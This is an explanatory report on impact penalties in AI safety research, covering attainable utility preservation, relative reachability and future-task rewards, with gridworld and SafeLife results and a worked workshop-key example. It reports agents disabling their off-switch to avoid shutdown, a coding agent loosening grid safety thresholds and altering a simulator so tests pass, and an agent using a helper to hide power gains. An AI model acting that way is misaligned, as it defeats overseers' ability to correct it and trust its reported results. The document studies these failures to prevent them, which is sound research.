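# Impact penalties that protect other agents' ability to achieve their goals

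## What an impact penalty is, and whose abilities it can protect

An impact penalty is a term that a designer subtracts from an AI agent's reward to discourage the agent from changing what anyone can achieve afterwards. The idea comes from AI safety research on side effects, meaning the damage an agent does to its surroundings while pursuing a task. The best-known penalties measure that damage by changes in the agent's own later abilities, but a smaller group uses changes in the abilities of the people or other AI agents affected. In this report, the acting agent is the AI agent whose objective the designer is writing, and an affected agent is a person or another agent whose prospects the acting agent can change.

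### Rewards, returns and values

Most of this work uses the language of reinforcement learning, a branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from experience to collect reward. The standard model is the Markov decision process, or MDP, which Sutton and Barto's textbook sets out in the chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes*. At each time step the agent observes the state of its environment and picks an action. The environment then moves to a new state and returns a number, the reward. The probabilities of the next state and reward depend only on the current state and action, so the state has to contain everything about the past that affects what happens next. One of the chapter's examples is a robot that collects empty cans. Its state is its battery charge, high or low. It can search for cans or wait for someone to bring one, and when the charge is low it can also recharge. The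 reward is 1 for each can and −3 for running the battery flat.

A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action in each state. The return is the sum of the rewards from some moment onward, usually with later rewards shrunk by a discount factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = R_{t+1} + \gamma R_{t+2} + \gamma^2 R_{t+3} + \dots$$

With γ = 0.9, a reward of 10 that arrives on the third step adds 8.1 to the return. An agent with γ near 0 gives little weight to anything beyond its next reward, and it gives later rewards more weight as γ approaches 1.

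The value function of a policy gives, for every state, the expected return of an agent that starts there and follows that policy. The optimal value of a state, written $v_*(s)$, is the highest expected return that any policy can reach from it. It obeys a consistency condition called the Bellman optimality equation:

$$v_*(s) = \max_a \sum_{s',\,r} p(s', r \mid s, a)\,[\,r + \gamma\, v_*(s')\,]$$

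The best an agent can expect from its current state is the immediate reward of its best action plus the discounted optimal value of the next state, averaged over the states that action could lead to.

The same chapter has a golf example that is useful for understanding impact penalties. Each stroke gives a reward of −1, so the value of a position is minus the number of strokes still needed. A golfer who always uses the putter needs six strokes from the tee, so the tee has a value of −6. A golfer who may also use a driver can hole the ball with two drives and a putt, so the tee has a value of −3 for that golfer. The ball's position and the goal are the same in both cases, and only the available strokes differ. Attainable value, the expected return an agent can get from a given state for a given goal, therefore depends on the agent. A change to the course can greatly reduce attainable value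 for one golfer without affecting it for another.

### What a task reward leaves out

Amodei, Olah and colleagues (2016), in *Concrete Problems in AI Safety*, gave the example that most later papers repeat. A robot gets reward for moving a box across a room, and a vase of water stands in the way. If the quickest route goes through the vase, the robot will probably knock it over, because its reward doesn't depend on the vase. The designer can add a penalty for breaking the vase, but the robot could also short out an electrical socket or damage the walls, and nobody can list every such disruption beforehand. Amodei and colleagues write that an objective covering one aspect of a large environment may "implicitly express indifference" about the others. An agent that is indifferent to the rest of its environment will accept major damage there in exchange for a tiny gain on the task.

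*Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) divides the ideal reward into a part for the task and a part for how the agent should treat its environment regardless of the task. Designers build the agent for the task, so they can usually anticipate what matters for it. The environment part is much harder to specify because it has to cover everything that should stay as it is. This difficulty is related to the frame problem, an old problem in AI about how to state what an action leaves unchanged.

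*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) gives a formal reason to doubt that a designer can leave some things out of a robot's objective and expect the effects to stay small. In its model, a person cares about several attributes of the world, the attributes compete for limited resources, and the robot's objective includes only some of them. If the robot's optimization settles on a final state, every omitted attribute ends at its minimum. If one were above its minimum, the robot could lower it slightly, use the freed resources to raise an attribute in the objective, and score higher, so the state would not be final. Reaching the minimum need not be a disaster, but a second theorem shows that the person's utility falls below any chosen level if an omitted attribute can sink far enough and the feasible states at or above each level of utility form a closed and bounded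 set. In the paper's example, the designers of a content recommender care about ad revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being but reward only the first two, and overall utility rises for a while and then drops.

The result depends on endless optimization in a world where everything trades off against everything else, and many real tasks stop well before that. Still, it explains why omissions from an objective are so harmful when the agent is competent. Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy (2026), in *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe*, make a more recent argument about how much a designer would have to specify. They describe a coding agent that maintains the software of an energy grid and gets reward for few outages and for passing simulation tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety thresholds that trigger them, then alters the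 simulator so that the tests still pass. The designer can patch either failure after noticing it, but they argue that too many other failures would follow for patching to work. They prove a lower bound on how much information about the designer's preferences a reward must contain before a very capable agent can pursue it safely, and they judge that amount prohibitive in realistic settings.

Their main theorem assumes that the true rewards of different outcomes are independent, so learning the reward of one outcome gives no information about the others. An extension lets whole clusters of outcomes share a reward, and they expect the bound to stay large. An impact penalty relies on the assumption that preferences have more structure than this. Much of what people would mind losing would have to depend on what they are still able to do, which a designer can try to measure without listing outcomes.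 *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) gives a different reason to look for a general device of this kind. It compares rewards with contracts between people and treats gaps in a reward as fundamental, though an engineer might see them only as careless work.

### From side effects to externalities

The obvious general approach is to penalize any change. Amodei and colleagues considered subtracting the distance between the current state and the initial one from the agent's reward, but recognized that such an agent would resist every source of change, including other people's actions. The distance also depends on how the designer describes the world. A spinning fan, for example, can be described as constant or as always changing.

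A deeper problem is that the size of a change is a poor guide to whether anyone minds it. Lindner and colleagues imagine an AI system that runs a chemical plant under a penalty on the mass of waste it releases. The system picks the reaction that produces the least waste per unit of output, even if that waste is toxic and another reaction would release slightly more waste in the form of harmless oxygen. Adjusting the size of the penalty does not help, because a large penalty shuts the plant down and a small one leaves the toxic reaction in place.

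For this reason, Amodei and colleagues called avoiding side effects a proxy for avoiding negative externalities. In economics, a negative externality is a harm that a decision causes to people who had no part in making it. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) applies the term to an AI agent that places an order on its user's behalf. The order affects a rival's revenue and perhaps the safety of workers, though none of these people took part in authorizing the agent to act. *Governing AI Agents* (2025) criticizes research on aligning one AI agent with one user for leaving out such third parties.

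The amount of physical change is a fairly good proxy for harm because people have already arranged much of the world to suit themselves, so a random disturbance is more likely to hurt than to help. But the size of a change doesn't always match the harm it does. A robot that clears a fallen tree from a public path causes a large side effect that everyone likes. A robot that walks off with a key moves only a few grams of metal, but may leave someone unable to work for the day. A penalty on physical change gets both cases wrong, whereas a penalty based on what people can still achieve might get them right. *Be Considerate* (Alizadeh Alamdari, Klassen and colleagues, 2022) takes the second approach, defining a negative side effect as one that impedes the future well-being or agency of other agents.

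### The general form

Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2018), in *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability*, wrote the penalized reward in a form that covers most later proposals. The agent gets its task reward minus a weight times the deviation of the current state from a baseline state. When attainable value supplies the measure of deviation and only losses count, the formula becomes

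$$R(s) = R_{\text{task}}(s) - \lambda \sum_i w_i \,\max\big(0,\; V_i(s_{\text{base}}) - V_i(s)\big)$$

Here $s$ is the state the acting agent has brought about and $s_{\text{base}}$ is the baseline. Each $V_i$ is the attainable value for one agent with one goal, and $w_i$ is its weight in the total. The number λ, zero or larger, sets how heavily the whole penalty counts against the task.

The designer can set the baseline to the state in which the acting agent started, or to the state that would have come about had it done nothing. The two are the same unless something else changes the environment, such as other people acting in it. The maximum with zero means that the acting agent is penalized for making someone worse off but gets no extra reward for making someone better off. Attainable utility preservation, a well-known penalty on changes in the agent's own abilities, uses the absolute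 difference instead, so it penalizes gains as much as losses. *Autonomous Alignment with Human Value on Altruism through Considerate Self-imagination* (2025) counts only the negative changes. Other designs drop the subtraction and reward the acting agent for the returns of those who come after it.

Krakovna and colleagues use the example of making an omelette to explain why they use a penalty rather than a flat prohibition. An agent forbidden to do anything irreversible could not break the eggs. With a penalty of suitable size, the agent breaks the eggs because the task reward for the omelette is large, but it still walks around a vase because the detour takes only a little time.

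### A robot, a person and one key

In an invented case that illustrates the formula, a robot finishes a job in a workshop that a person will use next, and it holds the key to the tools. At the start, the person could expect a return of 8 from their own task, and the robot could also expect 8 if it took on that task. Nothing else in the workshop changes, so the starting state is the baseline. The robot can end its job in four ways, and putting the key back takes time.

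| Ending | Robot's task reward | Robot's attainable value for the person's task | Person's attainable value | Person's loss from 8 | Penalized score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the key | 10 | 10 | 0 | 8 | 10 − 8λ |
| Lock the door with a code only the robot knows | 9.5 | 8 | 0 | 8 | 9.5 − 8λ |
| Hang the key high | 9 | 9 | 6 | 2 | 9 − 2λ |
| Hang the key low | 8 | 8 | 8 | 0 | 8 |

With no penalty (λ = 0), the robot keeps the key because that earns the largest task reward, 10. The person can then do nothing. If the penalty counts the person's loss once, when the job ends, keeping the key scores 10 − 8λ, the high hook scores 9 − 2λ, and the low hook scores 8. The robot picks the highest score, so it keeps the key for λ below 1/6, hangs it high for λ between 1/6 and 1/2, and hangs it low for λ above 1/2. It never chooses the coded lock, which scores half a point less than keeping the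 key at every λ.

Each threshold is the task reward the robot gives up per unit of loss it spares the person. Hanging the key on the high hook instead of keeping it lowers the task reward by 1 and the person's loss by 6, or 1/6 per unit. Using the low hook instead of the high one lowers the task reward by another 1 but the loss by only 2, or 1/2 per unit. A designer who sets λ is stating how much task reward a unit of the person's ability is worth. A limit on the loss can lead to the same choice. If the designer allowed the person to lose at most 2, the robot's best permitted ending would be the high hook, as it is for any λ between 1/6 and 1/2.

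Lindner and colleagues warn that λ is hard to set, and two of their reasons apply in the workshop. First, the right λ depends on the units of the task score. If the designer scored the person's task out of 80 instead of 8, every loss would be ten times larger and the thresholds would fall to 1/60 and 1/20, although nothing in the workshop had changed. Second, designers tend to start with a large λ and lower it until the agent does something useful, which can skip over important values. A designer who starts at 1 and goes down in steps of 0.45 sees the robot use the low hook at 1 and 0.55, then pocket the key at 0.1, and misses the whole range in which it uses the high hook. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) replaces the fixed λ with one that the system recalibrates as it runs, with formal guarantees on how often violations occur.

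The calculations above use the person's column. A designer might instead apply the same loss-only penalty to the robot's own column, on the theory that an agent that keeps its own options open will keep other people's open too. The robot starts at 8 and ends at 10, 8, 9 or 8, so it never loses anything and the penalty is zero in every row. The robot therefore keeps the key however large λ is.

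## Attainable utility preservation: the agent's own ability and other people's

Attainable utility preservation (AUP) penalizes gains as well as losses, so it would have penalized the workshop robot for keeping the key. Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli proposed it in *Conservative Agency* (2019) as protection against task rewards that designers get wrong.

"Conservative Agency via Attainable Utility Preservation" treats writing a reward as a game with many rounds. The designers write a reward, the agent optimizes it, and the designers correct any mistakes they see before the next round. A factory robot that goes to the wrong place loses a little time in one round. A robot that breaks expensive equipment also affects later rounds, because correcting the reward won't repair the equipment. The agent therefore needs to stay able to optimize the correct reward, even though nobody has written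 it yet.

AUP relies on a guess that side effects that hinder one goal usually hinder many others. Spilled paint hinders every goal that needs a clean floor, and broken equipment hinders everything the factory might make with it. If the guess is right, an agent that stays able to pursue a set of arbitrary goals will probably stay able to pursue the correct one.

### How the penalty works

Besides the task reward $R$, the designer supplies a set of auxiliary reward functions $R_1, \dots, R_N$. The set need not contain the correct reward, and the designer can even generate it at random. The agent learns a Q-function for each auxiliary reward. The Q-value $Q_{R_i}(s,a)$ is the attainable value for $R_i$ with the first action fixed, which is the expected return under $R_i$ if the agent takes action $a$ in state $s$ and then acts optimally for $R_i$.

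The agent also has an action that does nothing, written ∅. The penalty for any other action is the total difference it makes to the Q-values, compared with doing nothing:

$$\text{Penalty}(s,a) = \sum_{i=1}^{N} \big|\,Q_{R_i}(s,a) - Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)\,\big|$$

The units of an auxiliary reward are arbitrary, so AUP divides the penalty by a scaling term. If all the auxiliary rewards are positive, the designer can use the sum of the Q-values for doing nothing:

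$$R_{\text{AUP}}(s,a) = R(s,a) - \lambda\, \frac{\text{Penalty}(s,a)}{\sum_i Q_{R_i}(s,\varnothing)}$$

Suppose two auxiliary rewards each have a Q-value of 5 for doing nothing, and an action changes these values to 6 and 3. The penalty is 1 + 2 = 3, because the gain and the loss both count. With a scaling term of 10 and λ at 0.67, the default in the first experiments, taking the action subtracts about 0.2 from the agent's task reward.

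Dividing the penalty by the scaling term removes one of the difficulties that Lindner and colleagues raised about λ. If the designer scores every auxiliary goal out of 80 instead of 8, the penalty and the scaling term both grow tenfold and the agent behaves as before. The scale of the task reward still matters, so a designer who doubles that reward must also double λ to get the same behavior. Turner and colleagues suggest reading λ loosely as the designer's belief about how wrong the task reward might be.

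### Five gridworlds and random goals

The first experiments used five small gridworlds, each with one possible side effect. The agent could move in four directions or stay put, for at most 20 steps. It earned a reward of 1 for completing its task, which in four of the levels meant reaching a goal cell. The experimenters subtracted 2 from its performance score if it caused the side effect, but the agent never saw this deduction.

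- In Options, a crate stands in the way, and pushing it downward wedges it in a corner for good.
- In Damage, a person paces across the route, and the agent can bump into them.
- In Correction, the agent will soon be shut down unless it disables an off-switch within two steps.
- In Offset, the task is to save a vase from the end of a conveyor belt, and the side effect is putting it back on the belt afterwards.
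- In Interference, a pallet is moving toward a person, and the agent can block it. Turner's blog post *penalizing impact via attainable utility preservation* presents the pallet as sushi that the person is about to eat.

For each trial, Turner and colleagues drew 30 random auxiliary rewards, each assigning a number between 0 and 1 to every state of the gridworld. The agent learned the Q-values over 6,000 episodes, exploring at random for the first 4,000. The full version of AUP then used these values while planning nine steps ahead with a perfect model of the level. Turner and colleagues compared it with an agent that had no penalty, with versions of AUP that each changed one design choice, and with relative reachability, Krakovna and colleagues' penalty on losses in the agent's ability to reach states.

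| Agent | Options | Damage | Correction | Offset | Interference |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | fail | fail | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP in full | pass | pass | pass | pass | pass |
| AUP without planning | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP counting only losses | pass | pass | fail | pass | pass |
| AUP compared with the starting state | pass | pass | fail | pass | fail |
| AUP compared with never having acted | pass | pass | pass | fail | pass |
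| Relative reachability | pass | pass | fail | fail | pass |

Only the full version passed all five levels. Of the two versions with a different baseline, one failed by stopping the pallet and the other by returning the vase to the belt.

Five random goals were enough for AUP in Options, which is surprisingly few. If the optimal values of different rewards were unrelated, a designer would have to draw an enormous number of random rewards to find one that discouraged wedging crates. Turner and colleagues take the small number as support for their guess that an action that makes one goal harder to achieve tends to make others harder too. However, the levels are tiny, which favors this result. A random reward over the states of such a small world gives a value to every position of the crate, so an action that permanently rules out many positions is likely to change the best achievable score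 for almost any such reward. It is much less obvious that random goals would be as sensitive to what people care about in a large world.

The experiments also showed that the penalty can stop the agent from finishing the task. Reaching the goal cell ends the episode, so the agent can't collect any more auxiliary reward and all the Q-values drop to zero. The penalty then equals the scaling term, and the net reward for finishing is 1 − λ. The agent still gains 0.33 by finishing at λ = 0.67, but it never finishes when λ is above 1. Turner and colleagues suggest lowering λ from a high starting value, the procedure Lindner and colleagues warned about.

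### Why AUP penalizes gains

Turner and colleagues added a penalty on gains to discourage the agent from resisting shutdown, not because anyone minds if it gets better at the correct task. Designers can only correct an agent that lets them. An agent that expects to be shut down if it does nothing has a reason to hide or to disable the switch, because it can't earn anything once it is off. Doing so leaves it better able to pursue almost every auxiliary goal than if it were off. A penalty that counts only losses therefore doesn't penalize resisting shutdown, and both losses-only agents in the table disabled the switch.

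The agent also has to look far enough ahead. Suppose the only auxiliary reward is 1 for every step the agent stays on. With the discount factor of 0.996 used in the experiments, staying on forever has a value of 1/(1 − 0.996) = 250. An agent that compares disabling the switch now with waiting one step finds a difference of only 1, because it could still disable the switch after waiting. An agent that compares disabling the switch with doing nothing until shutdown finds a difference of about 250. This is why AUP failed Correction without planning and passed with it.

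Money, tools, access and other forms of power help with nearly any goal, so an agent that acquires them raises many of its auxiliary Q-values at once. A penalty on absolute changes in those values also discourages the agent from gaining power, whereas a penalty on decreases alone lets it do so without limit.

The drawback is that AUP also penalizes improvements. A robot that clears a fallen tree from a public path can then reach places it couldn't reach before, and AUP penalizes it for that change. The penalty would be the same for felling a tree across an open path if that lowered the robot's Q-values by as much as clearing the path raised them. When the improvement is the task, the task reward can outweigh the penalty. Improvements that nobody asked for bring no task reward, so an AUP agent will tend not to make them.

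### SafeLife and a single learned goal

In *Avoiding Side Effects in Complex Environments*, Turner, Ratzlaff and Tadepalli (2020) moved from the gridworlds, which had a few dozen states each, to SafeLife, a set of test tasks with billions of states. SafeLife builds on Conway's Game of Life, in which the cells of a grid live or die depending on how many living neighbors they have. The agent walks around the grid and earns reward for creating gray cells in marked places or for removing red ones. The grid also contains fragile patterns of green cells, which don't affect the task reward. The side-effect score measures how much the green cells at the end differ from how they would have been without the agent.

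Random rewards over the full observations would have taken far too long to learn, so the researchers generated one auxiliary reward automatically. The agent first moved at random for 100,000 steps. The researchers used its observations to train an autoencoder, a neural network that compresses its input, to reduce each observation to a single number. They used that number as the auxiliary reward without choosing what it would represent. The agent spent a million steps learning the Q-values for this reward and then 3.9 million steps on the penalized task, while λ rose from 0.001 to 0.1. The comparison agent used the same algorithm without the penalty.

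| SafeLife task | Side effects, relative to no penalty | Reward, relative to no penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Create cells | 27.8% | higher |
| Create cells, more green patterns | 63% | lower |
| Create cells, with random sources of new cells | 39% | 111% |
| Remove cells | about 75% | about equal |

These were good results for 2020, when most work on side effects used toy levels. An agent trained with a simpler penalty, on cells that differ from their initial state, caused fewer side effects in some of the static tasks, where that penalty measures nearly the same thing as the side-effect score. But it earned less reward, and when new cells appeared at random, it wandered and usually earned none.

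The exact percentages are less reliable than the general direction. In a separate test of different settings, the same default version of AUP had just over half the side effects of the unpenalized agent on the first task, well above 27.8%. The researchers also tested the agents in the same environments they used for training.

A more serious puzzle is that in SafeLife, AUP did worse with four or eight auxiliary rewards than with one. If AUP works because it protects many goals at once, more rewards should help, as they did in the gridworlds. Turner and colleagues suspected that optimal values are so strongly correlated that one goal is enough, but they couldn't explain why extra goals hurt. They also wondered whether the penalty was partly acting as a hint that helped the agent learn the task faster. When they raised the final λ to 0.5, the agent became more cautious, and at higher values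 it stopped moving.

### Two meanings of preserving someone's goals

The auxiliary rewards can be anything, so a designer might try to protect a person by adding that person's reward, $R_P$, to the set. But AUP computes every Q-value from the agent's own actions, so it measures the return the agent could get by optimizing $R_P$, not the return the person could get with their own strength, knowledge and access. Even a perfect copy of the person's reward would therefore protect only the agent's ability to optimize that reward.

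Turner intended attainable utility preservation to preserve the agent's own ability to achieve goals. In a 2021 interview on the podcast AXRP, Turner described the original idea as an agent "preserving its ability to do a range of different things" without knowing the human goal it would eventually have to pursue. Turner's thesis, *On Avoiding Power-Seeking by Artificial Intelligence* (2022), calls the resulting behavior option-preserving, again referring to the agent's options.

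Preserving the agent's own ability makes sense in the repeated game between designers and agent, because the designers get what they want through the agent and so need it to stay capable. This argument doesn't apply to people who want to do something themselves, or who have no say in the agent's next reward. Both are true of the person who needs the workshop after the robot.

AUP avoided the pacing person in the Damage gridworld, but this does not refute the worry, because the person is only a moving object in the level. Bumping into the person removes them, so the agent can no longer reach any state that contains them. This changes the agent's Q-values, much as wedging the crate does. The SafeLife paper states that its method does not model another agent.

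The two meanings differ in the workshop example. Suppose the designer penalizes absolute change in the robot's own attainable value for the person's task. As before, the penalty is applied once, at the end of the job, with no scaling term.

| Ending | Robot's task reward | Change in robot's attainable value | Penalized score | Person's loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Keep the key | 10 | +2 | 10 − 2λ | 8 |
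| Lock the door with a code only the robot knows | 9.5 | 0 | 9.5 | 8 |
| Hang the key high | 9 | +1 | 9 − λ | 2 |
| Hang the key low | 8 | 0 | 8 | 0 |

For λ below 1/4, the robot keeps the key. Above 1/4, it locks the door with the code, and raising λ further doesn't change this. The robot can still get in and do the person's task as well as before, so the lock doesn't reduce its own attainable value, but the person can't get in. The penalty on losses let the robot keep the key, and the penalty on absolute change only makes it switch to a different way of shutting the person out. Both losses appear only in the column for the person's attainable values.

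This result depends on the coded lock. Without it, the robot would keep the key for λ below 1 and hang it on the low hook for λ above 1. The penalty on the robot's gains would then protect the person by accident, because the robot would gain from keeping the same key that the person would lose. In general, a penalty on the agent's own ability is a good substitute for a penalty on the person's when the agent and the person depend on the same things in the same way, as with a vase or a machine that both could use. It can also work when one side's gain is the other's loss, if the penalty counts gains as well as losses. It fails when an action affects the person but doesn't change the agent's ability.

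Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues found failures of this kind in a simulated kitchen. They compared an agent that considered the next cook's ability with one that considered how well it could do the next cook's task itself. The second agent used a method adapted from later work by Krakovna and colleagues. In one scenario, cooking left the kitchen contaminated with peanut. The first agent spent two steps disinfecting it. The second agent, which had no allergy, did a quick one-step clean, and the next cook, who was allergic, could not cook at all. In another scenario, the second agent was tall and put the salt on the top shelf, so a shorter cook needed an extra step. The second agent's method was not AUP, but it failed because it measured the agent's own ability, as AUP does.

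### Measuring the person's ability instead

Once the designer measures the person's ability, there is little reason to penalize gains. Gains in the robot's ability might help it avoid correction, whereas gains in the person's ability usually help the person correct the robot. Suppose the robot could hang the key low and also oil a stiff lock, for the same task reward of 8, and this raised the person's attainable value from 8 to 9. With a penalty on absolute change, oiling the lock would lower the robot's score to 8 − λ, so it would leave the lock stiff. With a penalty only on losses, it would be indifferent. A strict penalty on any change in what people can achieve would give an AI system a constant reason not to help anyone beyond its assigned task.

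A designer can use different rules for the person's ability and the robot's. If the penalty is λ for every unit the person loses and λ for every unit the robot gains, the original four endings score 10 − 10λ (keeping the key), 9.5 − 8λ (the coded lock), 9 − 3λ (the high hook) and 8 (the low hook). The robot keeps the key for λ below 1/7, uses the high hook up to 1/3 and the low hook beyond that, and never uses the coded lock. With a penalty only on the person's loss, the thresholds were 1/6 and 1/2, so also penalizing the robot's gains makes it give up the key at a lower λ.

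This arrangement needs information that AUP doesn't. An agent can learn its own Q-values by trying things out. To estimate the person's Q-values, the designer needs some account of what the person wants and can do.

Alizadeh Alamdari and colleagues credit Turner with an earlier, informal discussion of other agents' abilities in a 2019 series of blog posts. Turner describes an event's impact on someone as the change in their ability to get what they want. The same event can affect different agents in opposite ways. When the sea floods a forest, the deer's prospects collapse and the fish's improve. Later work on considerate agents used a similar idea.

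Yet the penalty Turner recommended in those posts is meant to protect people indirectly, by limiting the agent's own power. He reasoned that agents with bad goals cause catastrophes mainly by gaining power, so an agent that gains none will leave people's abilities roughly intact, even if it doesn't know who they are or what they want.

If the conjecture holds, this approach is attractive because it doesn't require modelling anyone. But the conjecture concerns catastrophes, and much of what people would like an assistant to avoid is less severe. The measure can also fail to detect gains in power. In the coded lock example, the robot has arguably gained power over the person, who now has to ask it for the code, but its own attainable value hasn't changed. An agent might also avoid detection by building a helper to hold power on its behalf.

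Work since 2025 has taken AUP in other directions. *Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* keeps the sum of absolute differences from a cautious default action but replaces the Q-values with scores from overseers such as smaller AI models, so the penalty need not measure anyone's ability. Nayebi (2025), in *Core Safety Values for Provably Corrigible Agents*, uses AUP in a design for corrigible agents, meaning agents that let people correct them or switch them off. Such an agent may be unsure what state the world is in, so Nayebi compares its beliefs before and after it acts:

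$$\text{BeliefAUP} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} \big|\,m_i(b) - m_i(b')\,\big|$$

Here $b$ is the agent's belief about the state before the action and $b'$ is its belief afterwards. Each of the $k$ auxiliary functions gives every state a score between 0 and 1, and $m_i(b)$ is the average score from function $i$, weighted by how likely the agent thinks each state is. The penalty ranks fourth of five objectives, after deferring to the person, keeping the off-switch usable and telling the truth, and before the task.

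Nayebi analyzes a one-round game in which the agent can act at once, wait for the person's approval or shut itself down. If the weights on the five objectives are far enough apart, an agent following any optimal policy waits, tells the truth and leaves the chance of a successful shutdown unchanged. It pursues the task only within those limits. Another theorem covers agents that act over many steps and create copies of themselves. It bounds the probability of a violation when the agent has learned its objectives imperfectly.

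The second objective in Nayebi's ranking comes closest to protecting a person's ability. It uses an auxiliary function that equals 1 if the agent would shut down when the person chose to switch it off, and 0 otherwise. This function measures something the person can do, which the original AUP never did. But it covers only the one ability the designer specified, so a robot with this objective would keep its off-switch working but could still lock the workshop.

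## Rewards for keeping future tasks possible, and the baseline they need

AUP subtracts a penalty when an agent's abilities change. In *Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks*, Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues (2020) instead add a reward for the abilities the agent still has once its task is over. They argue that side effects matter because someone may later want the agent to do something else in the same place. For example, an agent that breaks a vase can't later put flowers in it. With this approach, the designer only has to define the possible future tasks, which they consider simpler than defining side effects.

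### A hypothetical second task

The method treats the current task as the first of two. The second is unknown and begins in whatever state the first leaves behind. Krakovna and colleagues use simple second tasks in which the agent has to reach one particular state of the environment. It gets a reward of 1 on arrival and nothing otherwise, and every state is equally likely to be the goal.

If the quickest route from state $s$ to the goal of task $i$ takes $N_i(s)$ steps, the agent's attainable value for that task is

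$$V_i^*(s) = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{N_i(s)}\big]$$

With γ = 0.9, a goal three steps away has a value of 0.73, and a goal the agent can no longer reach has a value of 0. The auxiliary reward is a weighted average of these values:

$$r_{\text{aux}}(s) = \beta\, D(s) \sum_i F(i)\, V_i^*(s)$$

Here $F(i)$ is the probability that task $i$ comes next, which is one divided by the number of states. The weight β sets how much future tasks count compared with the current one. The factor $D(s)$ is 1 if the current task ends in state $s$. Otherwise it is 1 − γ, because the method uses the discount factor γ to set the probability, 1 − γ at each step, that the current task stops and the next one begins.

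Before each real action, the agent estimates this reward by simulating its best attempt at each of a random sample of future tasks, starting from its current state. It records $\gamma^n$ for an attempt that takes $n$ steps and 0 for one that fails. It then multiplies the average by $\beta D(s)$ and adds the product to its task reward. The designer picks the highest β at which the agent still completes its task.

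An older method rewards the agent for being able to return to its starting state. This is the same formula with only one future task, and it stops working once the current task requires anything irreversible. An agent that has to break eggs to make an omelette loses the whole reward when it breaks the first egg, so it gets no further penalty for setting the kitchen on fire. With many future tasks, the agent still loses reward for the fire, because the fire makes many more of those tasks impossible.

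Weighting all states equally is convenient but arbitrary. Suppose a vase can stand in 20 places or lie broken, while a file is either present or deleted. Breaking the vase puts 20 of every 21 states out of reach, and deleting the file puts out half, so breaking the vase counts for nearly twice as much, whatever the file contains. Krakovna and colleagues suggest learning the distribution of future tasks from human feedback, but they don't test this in their experiments.

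### Why the plain version takes food from people

An agent with this reward has a reason to stop anything that would make future tasks impossible, no matter who is doing it. For example, when a person eats a meal, every future task that involves the food becomes impossible, and the agent can keep those tasks possible by taking the food away.

Krakovna and colleagues call this interference, meaning a departure from the baseline for some purpose other than the current task. Their baseline is a policy, written π′, that stands for a default course of action such as doing nothing. To test for interference, they delete the task reward and keep only the auxiliary reward. The value of a policy π from the starting state is then

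$$W_\pi(s_0) = \mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_{k=0}^{\infty} \gamma^k\, r_{\text{aux}}(s_k)\Big]$$

An agent with no task has an interference incentive if some policy π does better than the default policy π', meaning $W_\pi(s_0) > W_{\pi'}(s_0)$. Such an agent should never gain by departing from the default.

The paper's smallest example has two states, which can be illustrated with the meal. In the first state the food is on the plate, and in the second the person has eaten it. If the agent does nothing, the first state irreversibly turns into the second. The agent can also stay in the first state by holding on to the food. With γ = 0.9, β = 1 and both states equally likely as future goals, an agent that does nothing gets a total auxiliary return of 0.545, and an agent that keeps the food gets 0.95. To remove the incentive to keep the food by changing the goal probabilities, a designer would have to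 make the eaten-meal state at least ten times as likely as the other.

The definition applies whether or not anyone welcomes the event. In the Interference gridworld, most people would want the agent to stop the moving object if it is a pallet, but not if it is the person's sushi. An agent without an interference incentive has no reason to stop it in either case.

### Crediting only what was possible anyway

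The remedy is to reward the agent only for future tasks that would also have been possible under the baseline policy. Suppose the agent has reached state $s$ after some number of steps. A simulated reference agent follows the baseline policy from the same start for the same number of steps and reaches state $s'$. Both then attempt the same future task. Whichever arrives first waits for the other, and the reward comes only when both are at the goal. The time to the reward is therefore the longer of the two times:

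$$V_i^*(s, s') = \mathbb{E}\big[\gamma^{\max(N_i(s),\, N_i(s'))}\big]$$

In a deterministic environment, where every action has exactly one possible result, this becomes

$$V_i^*(s, s') = \min\big(V_i^*(s),\, V_i^*(s')\big)$$

In the meal example, the reference agent always ends up in a state where the meal has been eaten, so the acting agent no longer gets credit for being able to reach the state with food on the plate.

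| Auxiliary reward | Total if the person eats | Total if the agent keeps the food |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 0.545 | 0.95 |
| With the baseline policy | 0.545 | 0.50 |

Keeping the food is now slightly worse than doing nothing, because it leaves the agent one step further than the reference agent from the goal of the meal being eaten.

The general proof starts from the fact that the longer of the two times is never less than the reference agent's own time. No state can therefore give the acting agent more reward than the reference state would. An agent that follows the baseline policy is always in the reference state and receives that maximum at every step, so no other policy can do better, whatever the distribution of future tasks.

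With this change, the reward gives the agent the same incentives as relative reachability, the penalty that Krakovna and colleagues had proposed in 2018. Relative reachability is the average loss in how easily the agent can reach each state $x$:

$$d_{RR}(s; s') = \frac{1}{|S|} \sum_{x} \max\big(0,\; R(s'; x) - R(s; x)\big)$$

The reachability $R(s;x)$ is again γ raised to the number of steps from $s$ to $x$. For any two numbers $a$ and $b$, $\min(a,b) = b - \max(0, b-a)$. If $a$ is the acting agent's value and $b$ is the reference agent's, the acting agent can't influence $b$, so raising the minimum is the same as reducing the loss, $\max(0, b-a)$. For example, if γ is 0.9, the reference agent is two steps from a goal and the acting agent is five steps away, their values are 0.81 and 0.59. The future-task reward adds 0.59, and relative reachability subtracts the difference of 0.22.

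The equivalence gives the older penalty a rationale, but it also means that the future-task reward probably shares one of that penalty's weaknesses. Relative reachability counts only losses, so, like the losses-only version of AUP, it doesn't discourage an agent from disabling its off-switch. If doing nothing leads to shutdown, the reference agent can't complete any future task after that point. The acting agent then earns no auxiliary reward whether or not it disables the switch, so only the task reward affects that choice.

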